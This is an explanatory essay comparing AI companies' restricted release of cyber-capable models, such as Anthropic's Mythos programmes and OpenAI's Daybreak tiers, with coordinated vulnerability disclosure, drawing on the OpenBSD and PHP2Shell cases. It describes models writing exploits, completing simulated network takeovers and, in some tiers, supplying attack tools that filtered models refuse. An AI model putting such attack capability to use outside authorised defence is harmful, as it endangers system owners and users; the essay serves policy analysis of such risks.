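# Restricted Release of Dangerous AI Capabilities: Arms Race, Responsible Disclosure or Something New

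## What restricted release is and how the current programmes work

Restricted release means giving an AI model, or its most dangerous capabilities, only to users the developer has vetted. It is also called controlled, trusted or structured access. In 2026, leading AI companies began restricting their best models for finding and attacking software flaws to vetted users, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has extended the practice to biology.

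In the best-known case, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. It instead gave a selected group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic's stated aim was to give defenders a head start by letting them use the model on their own software while attackers had nothing like it.

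Some observers compare restricted release to responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher privately reports a flaw to the company that can fix it. Others see it as a move in an arms race, and some think neither comparison fits. Which description fits best depends largely on what a company withholds, who gets access and how.

### One flaw in OpenBSD

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, a free operating system. Computers on the internet exchange data in numbered stretches, and a receiver can tell the sender which stretches have arrived so the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD's code for reading these reports did not check whether a reported stretch began before the oldest data still awaiting confirmation. Anyone could crash the machine by sending a report with an impossible starting point. In *Anthropic's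 Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up the surrounding code and found that it was 27 years old.

An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Here it would be a short program that sends the bad reports. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. OpenBSD's developers published theirs on 25 March 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced the model. It added one check that skips any report starting too early. Before then the flaw was a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that attackers, or others outside the vendor, know about while no patch exists. A patch protects only those who install it, so an attacker can still crash an OpenBSD server that doesn't have this one.

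Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it, so security people call the skill dual use. The request to an AI model can also look the same in both cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may maintain the code or may have copied it from a target. The model may help an intruder if it complies, but refusing would deny help to a legitimate maintainer. With restricted release, AI companies try to solve this problem by basing access on who the user is.

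### Why Anthropic judged the model dangerous

Crashing a server does modest harm, and Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits that take control of a machine. Anthropic had earlier given Claude Opus 4.6, then a current public model, a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment that Willison quotes, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more attempts. Firefox's makers had already patched all of these flaws in the next version, so the experiment measured how well the model turned known flaws into attacks, not whether it could break into an up-to-date browser. In a separate case Anthropic described, Mythos Preview linked four vulnerabilities into one browser exploit that escaped the barriers meant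 to contain it.

Outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network attack with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model,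 Opus 4.6.

These results have limits. AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulation contained no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", built around the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

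Part of that account was out of date within weeks. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Kumail Shah (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified in this case. He pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who had recently seen the large number of AI-written vulnerability reports they receive change from worthless to real findings. Their experience is good evidence that AI had become useful for finding vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because they were describing what people outside Anthropic could already do with other models. Some security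 experts were more sceptical, arguing that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

### Anthropic: a chosen group, then a split model, then applications

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing as an invitation-only programme. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which AI companies measure text). Anthropic at first limited what members could pass on. On 18 May it began letting them share information about threats with others who might be exposed to similar flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

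On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were reportedly among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

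In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it wanted to make Mythos-level models generally available once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards that strong yet. It considered the work urgent because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

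A week later Anthropic tried a different approach, releasing one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that touched on risky topics. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The company acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to err on the side of blocking, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A US government order interrupted access to both models later that month.

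The split changed what Anthropic was withholding. In April, the public had no access to the model. From June, the public could use it but was not permitted to use some of its abilities, a restriction that depends on how well the filters enforce it.

Ordinary users experience the restriction as a sudden switch to another model. Sebastian van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes working with Opus 5.5, a later public model, in September when a filter classed his session as cybersecurity, cut off the answer and handed the work to Opus 4.8. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user has never seen can trigger them. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day through Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program, which had existed since April alongside Glasswing and relaxed the filters on the company's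 less capable models.

In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Customers of its scanning service can have the model search a codebase and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot prompt it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model. The argument is sound but incomplete, since a precise description of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker. The scheme therefore relies on the rule that customers scan only code they own.

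On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two earlier programmes into one with three tiers, for which security teams apply (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members, who had by then reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, moved into the highest tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) added free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that provides critical infrastructure operators with engineers as well as models.

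### OpenAI: verified identity and graded permission

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individuals who verified their identity could do security work with less interference from the filters. Teams that needed still more permissive models could request an invitation. Automated monitors watched for suspicious activity.

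On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work and less likely to refuse it. Only users in the highest tiers could get it, beginning with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, but OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme as a whole. It justified this in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), saying that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promising objective criteria such as identity checks. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios reported the remark alongside Anthropic's much shorter access list.

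A demonstration published in May shows how the grades work. OpenAI gave its models a publicly known vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asked for a working exploit. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards declined and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live address, the trusted-access version declined, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the Cyber model mainly to comply more readily and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

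By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removed the outer filters from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested each version with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting round a login or linking several flaws together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, the same model under Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed this test to measure refusals, so the figures show what each version is allowed to do, not how skilled it is. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model's shorter reports.

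One of the sample requests asked for a Mac program that bypasses the password store and decrypts the browser's saved cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. A thief would want the same program, so at this level nearly all the protection comes from OpenAI knowing who the user is. Days earlier OpenAI, too, had held back a whole model, delaying its next one, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

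### The programmes in December 2026

The table shows the tiers at the beginning of December. It is based on two help pages, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak. Penetration testing means simulating an attack with the owner's permission.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work | Newest models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
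| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, enterprises, governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
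| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Everyone else uses the public models, which still review code and help to patch known flaws.

Anthropic demands more evidence from applicants at higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a passport or similar document, describes the work, and may have to take a live photograph. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, and attest to background checks on its staff. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service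 attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage.

Monitoring depends on keeping records. Anthropic stores what users of Mythos models send and receive for 30 days by default, and people may review what the automatic checks flag. Some customers are exempt from this storage. Anthropic plans to run its checks on records kept in customers' own systems. OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal undertakings, and does not exempt customers from storage by default. Neither company lets members pass access on to their own customers without separate approval.

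OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly swapped positions on access for individuals since April, when OpenAI was the one promising tools for every legitimate defender. An independent researcher can now apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, its most capable security model, and the company aims to answer within two days. The same researcher cannot apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red, which the company described in August as available to approved individuals, and Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's Defense tier does not cover exploit development or penetration testing. Still, OpenAI has tightened access to its most capable tools as its models improved, while Anthropic has widened access. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector defenders on a government cloud cleared for data under ITAR, the US rules on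 arms exports (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Both companies also keep a good deal of discretion. OpenAI weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no identity check can establish. Anthropic's October version of *Cyber Verification Program* calls for caution with, among others, organisations that could be compelled to hand over access and firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had reported in June that companies selling AI now help to decide which defenders get the best tools.

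Anthropic has a separate programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it announced together with its cyber programme when it released Mythos 5.1, according to George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Researchers apply to it for access to capabilities that the public models block because they could help someone make a weapon. Approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the public Fable 5.2 is again the same underlying model as the restricted one, so in biology, as in security, the company is withholding permission to use the model's full capabilities.

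### Five questions for every comparison

Whether restricted release resembles responsible disclosure, an arms race or some older form of control depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What does the developer withhold? It may be a whole model, permission to use part of one, or the details of a single flaw. The OpenBSD bug was gone once the patch was in, whereas a model that finds such bugs can go on to the next program.
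2. Who gains from the withholding? People who use the repaired software may gain, and so may the admitted firms, over competitors without access, and the developer, which sells the access.
3. Who learns what, and when? A flaw's maintainer, other firms that run the same code, the public and attackers may each find out at a different time, or not at all.
4. What ends the restriction? It could be a patch, a fixed deadline, better safeguards, or a rival's release of an equal model, which the first developer does not control.
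5. Who decides? In most tiers it is the company alone. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days.

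## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes. Many people call this responsible disclosure, a name some researchers dislike because it implies that publishing sooner is irresponsible. Security people call the agreed silence before publication an embargo.

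### From quarrel to deadline

Coordinated disclosure grew out of a dispute in the 1990s over how to report software flaws. Researchers who reported flaws privately to vendors often got no answer, or a letter from a lawyer, and the flaws stayed in the software. Some turned to full disclosure, which meant posting everything they knew, sometimes with a working exploit, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Vendors could hardly ignore a public flaw, but attackers read the same lists, and users had no patch.

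CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, took a middle course. It accepted reports from researchers and passed them to vendors. At first it generally published nothing until a fix existed, which suited slow vendors, but in 2000 it introduced a 45-day deadline. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard from 2014, describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories but sets no common deadline. The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives vendors. Google formed the team in 2014 to look for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies' products. In 2021 the team began waiting 30 days after an on-time patch before publishing details, so that users can install the patch before attackers read them.

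### One flaw in PHP

A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows who knows what at each step. PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. When a request reached that limit, PHP stopped mid-task and could leave behind a half-built record that it later read as complete. An attacker could send a carefully built form to control when PHP stopped, corrupt the server's memory and run code there without logging in. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-109618, but most people know it and a related flaw as PHP2Shell, the name of a tool that exploits them.

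A PHP developer was the first to notice signs of the problem, in 2024, while fixing an issue found by an outside audit. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody had a working attack, and each possible fix threatened to break existing websites, create new ways to crash a server or force many add-on developers to make changes. The security team decided by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for PHP development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

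Calif, a security firm, was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August 2026 one of its researchers reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. People outside the PHP project now knew about the flaw too. A finder usually wants a quick fix and public credit, whereas the maintainers wanted a fix that would not break millions of sites. They made the fix their top priority.

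*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the next dates. The team opened a private advisory on 27 August and a draft fix on 25 September, and finished the code on 18 October. PHP now lets the interrupted operation finish before stopping the request, a change that touched 390 files.

Before publication, PHP shared the patch with hosting companies, Linux distributors and other vendors so that they could have updates ready. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes a Foundation board member as saying that close to 100 organizations were observing the embargo. Each wanted to protect its own customers on the first day and had enough information to help an attacker.

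On 21 October, 71 days after the first report, PHP published the patch and the technical details together. Users could now protect themselves, and attackers could compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In the two years before that report, no outsider was in a position to publish, and the work drifted. This is a fair argument for deadlines but not proof, because the August reports also showed for the first time that the attack worked, which may itself have sped up the patch.

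### How long the deadline should be

A vendor has reasons to delay fixing a flaw, since it pays for the fix while its users bear most of the damage from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this conflict. A planner, such as CERT/CC, chooses when to publish the flaw, and the vendor, knowing that date, chooses when to release a patch. Releasing a patch sooner costs the vendor more, but delay increases users' losses because attackers may find the flaw on their own. Users' losses per day jump if the flaw becomes public before there is a patch.

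The deadline is *T*, the vendor releases the patch on day *τ*, finishing it by then costs *C(τ)*, and users lose *L(τ, T)*. The vendor bears only a share *λ* of those losses, for instance through lost customers, so it chooses *τ* to minimize *C + λL*, while the planner wants to minimize *C + L*. Because *λ* is less than 1, a vendor with no deadline patches too late. The planner can't set *τ* directly but can influence it by changing *T*.

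An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a fix costs the vendor 3,600 divided by the number of days it takes to produce it. Users lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 10 a day once it is public but unpatched. Everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released, and the vendor's own loss is a quarter of the users' losses.

| Deadline | Day of patch | Cost of fix | Users' losses | Total |
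|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | 38 | 95 | 110 | 205 |
| Instant publication | 38 | 95 | 380 | 475 |

The vendor finishes exactly on time with a 60-day deadline, since each day after the deadline would cost it ten times as much as a day before it. If the deadline is 30 days, finishing eight days late costs the vendor less than finishing on time, but the delay harms users. The best deadline therefore lies between instant publication and permanent secrecy.

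The best deadline depends on how fast attackers find flaws on their own. If each day of secrecy causes users 4 units of harm instead of 1, the best deadline in this example falls from 60 days to 38. A deadline shorter than 38 days would not help, because this vendor will not work any faster. Arora and colleagues also found that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and its result supports the same conclusion. Disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when the hacker could find a zero-day with little effort anyway. If the search takes a lot of effort, the main effect of the update is to show the hacker where to look.

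### Rescorla's doubt

The security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that looking for flaws improved security much. He argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that a flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps secret does harm only if attackers also find it or someone discloses it. Disclosure is itself risky because many users install patches late or never.

The argument implies a break-even point. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would find the flaw themselves. Let *S* be the harm they would then do before anyone noticed, and *Q* the harm they do after publication, while users are still patching. The expected harm is *p(S + Q)* from keeping quiet and *Q* from disclosing, so disclosure is better when *pS* is greater than *(1 − p)Q*. If *p* is 5.7%, *S* must be more than 16 times *Q*. If *p* is 87.5%, *S* only has to be more than one seventh of *Q*.

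So nearly everything depends on rediscovery, where a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. Simon (2004) objected on the same mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question and had not been studied enough.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Coordinated disclosure works if attackers do not already know about the flaw, if they rediscover it slowly enough for the vendor and users to patch it first, and if users can install the published patch faster than attackers can turn it into an exploit. If attackers already know about the flaw, an embargo leaves users exposed to them.

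In the 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. They estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws behind such exploits within a year. At a constant rate, the share within 90 days is 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365), or about 1.4%. If a vendor took the full 90 days to fix a flaw, someone else would disclose it first in about one case in 70.

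*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, gives a higher estimate, based on more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and other software. Between 15% and 20% of these flaws were found independently by at least two parties within a year. The table compares both estimates with a hypothetical case in which half of all remaining flaws are rediscovered every month.

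| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 15% to 20% a year | 0.3% to 0.4% | 3.9% to 5.4% |
| 50% a month | 15% | 87.5% |

In the hypothetical world, an embargo would have to end after about 15 hours to keep the risk at 1.4%.

The constant rate is a simplification that probably understates early rediscovery. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that about 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days, several times what a constant rate predicts. Rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the first find, perhaps because researchers adopt the same new tools and turn to the same software at the same time. The two studies also used different kinds of data. RAND's exploits came from a collection whose owners had strong reasons to keep them secret, while the other study's data came largely from software in which many people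 look for flaws and report them. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and stayed quiet, so the true rates may be higher.

### Maintainers lose faith in embargoes

By spring 2026, some open-source maintainers thought AI had already sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started a debate on a public security mailing list. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with a large language model (LLM), and so to stop handling such flaws in secret.

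Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, also gave practical reasons for publishing every report on arrival. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but the volume of reports was straining the process and causing accidental leaks. Developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to keep up. Immediate publication would let the whole community help, instead of a few exhausted specialists.

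He also passed on three arguments from colleagues for keeping embargoes. Under some business contracts, AI providers promise not to let one customer's secrets reach another. New data took about six months to reach public models, longer than any embargo. And AI services were slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could use one to find a flaw amounted to saying that anyone could find any flaw given time and money. This last argument was the strongest in April, but it weakens whenever models get cheaper or better.

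In the same discussion, Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau argued that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers wait (Tarreau, 2026). He thought a determined attacker could run a small model several times and find the same flaw as a large model, only more slowly. His practice was to fix flaws immediately, leave revealing details out of the public description of the change, and release the fix.

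Quiet fixes also hide security changes from the people who package the software for others, as Yves-Alexis Perez pointed out in an exchange with the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026). Packagers cannot read every change to every project, so without a warning they miss some that matter. Tarreau's method shortens the time in which only the maintainer has a fix, but it may lengthen the time before users get it.

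Others were starting to agree with Stanley. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, said that Linux kernel developers and the maintainers of three DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, seemed to agree that AI-found flaws are easy to find again. *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, a summary from the Linux news site LWN, describes maintainers seeing several people find the same flaw during a single embargo. Stanley stopped short of abolishing embargoes but kept advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones.

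### PHP2Shell leaks

The PHP flaw tested these arguments in October. PHP had planned to publish on Thursday 22 October, but on Tuesday an anonymous post about the flaw appeared on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots spread after its removal. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the poster later said they had not known about the restrictions. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP announced a release for Wednesday instead. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that PHP reserved the right to release even earlier if details came out or attacks began.

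The rumours were accurate about the danger but included poor advice for site owners. According to Daubois, the most repeated tip, switching off one upload setting, applied only to the related flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned removing the memory limit, the stopgap that PHP's advisory listed first. Removing the limit looks reckless to anyone who does not know how the attack works.

At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the agreed time, the company Chainguard published repaired versions of PHP. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had seen exploits in use, so waiting no longer made sense. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that they had seen only probing and attempts. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first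 sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the fix while most users still had nothing to install.

Lorenc also says that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. By his account, the company found the flaw itself that same night with its own tools, an advanced AI model and a basic request to look for bad vulnerabilities. If he is right, knowing that a serious flaw existed somewhere in PHP was nearly as useful as having the report. News of a flaw's existence often slips out during an embargo, and when it does, the embargo would protect much less than it used to.

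Several groups found the flaw. Calif and OpenAI reported it on the same day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it 13 days later. This case is not good evidence of how often different groups find the same flaw in general. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme aimed at PHP, so the first two reports came from people searching the same code at the same time, and the case is famous partly because so many people found the flaw.

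Someone outside the embargo may also have known about the flaw. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and one recorded an attempt to use the flaw on 17 October, three days before the leak. In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon could not say where the attacker had learned of the flaw or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. More attempts, apparently by several groups, followed in the hours before the patch. These attempts support Lorenc's view that attackers were already at work, but they don't show that anyone had succeeded.

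Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release. Within days, a decoy server run by a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity had recorded a successful attack. The security firm Dream then found traces of what appeared to be an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit to take full control of 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counted 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries.

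That is little damage for a flaw in software this common, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. One explanation, also relayed by Tsai, is that the exploit needs two requests to reach the same slot on a server. This is easy to arrange in a test but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. If so, the third condition held mainly because this flaw was awkward to exploit. Patching alone would not have been enough. Greig cites a survey that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running PHP versions too old to receive the fix, and an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

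The original repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from PHP2Shell.

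## Does restricted release count as responsible disclosure?

OpenAI and the security firm Calif followed coordinated disclosure when they told PHP's developers about the PHP2Shell flaw and tried to keep it from the public until there was a patch. Whether the public should have the AI models that find such flaws is a separate question. An AI company could report all or none of the flaws its model finds, whether or not it releases the model.

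People who call restricted release responsible disclosure may be referring to how Anthropic reports flaws or to its withholding of the model. The term fits the reporting, but it fits the withholding less well, because no patch can remove the model's ability to find the next flaw, and nobody outside the company can set a date for the model's release.

### How Anthropic reports flaws

In 2026 Anthropic followed the usual disclosure convention for flaws its models found in other people's software. It publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first, according to its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

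The company has since shortened these periods for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will have 30 days to fix critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target falls to seven days. Anthropic generally has a human researcher confirm each finding before reporting it, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

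The new deadline would have been too short for PHP. Thirty days plus the extension, counted from the first report on 11 August, would have ended on 24 September, one day before the PHP team opened its draft fix. Anthropic can allow more time for exceptionally complex repairs, and would have had to do so here. The model by Arora and colleagues implies that shorter deadlines still make sense if attackers now find flaws faster on their own. But shorter deadlines will also mean that more flaws are published without a patch.

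Anthropic also publishes a ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry is a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of one finding. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same hash, so the company can't quietly rewrite a finding. The ledger is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew about a flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared.

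In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic still hadn't disclosed after the 90-day deadline. It also complained that the policy was contradictory about when to publish. The wording for 2027 is still somewhat unclear, because Anthropic aims to share "details" as soon as a patch is out and "full technical details" about 30 days later, but doesn't define the difference.

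Anthropic at first limited what Glasswing members could share, which was a more serious departure from ordinary disclosure. A member might find a flaw that also endangered other firms and be unable to warn them. Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in May that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others". According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been privately pressing for the same thing. Anthropic loosened the limit that month.

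### GPT-2 and the borrowed name

The argument about withheld models goes back to February 2019. OpenAI had built GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, and feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It held back the larger versions, released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics then used the language of software security too.

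Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended his company's immediate release of its own model on similar grounds.

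In 2019 the comparison with software mostly helped people who wanted faster release, but in 2026 people use it to defend a decision to withhold.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with responsible disclosure was misleading for AI. They asked how much a publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are those who could use the knowledge but not discover it themselves. Defenders gain only if an effective fix exists and they can spread it at a reasonable cost.

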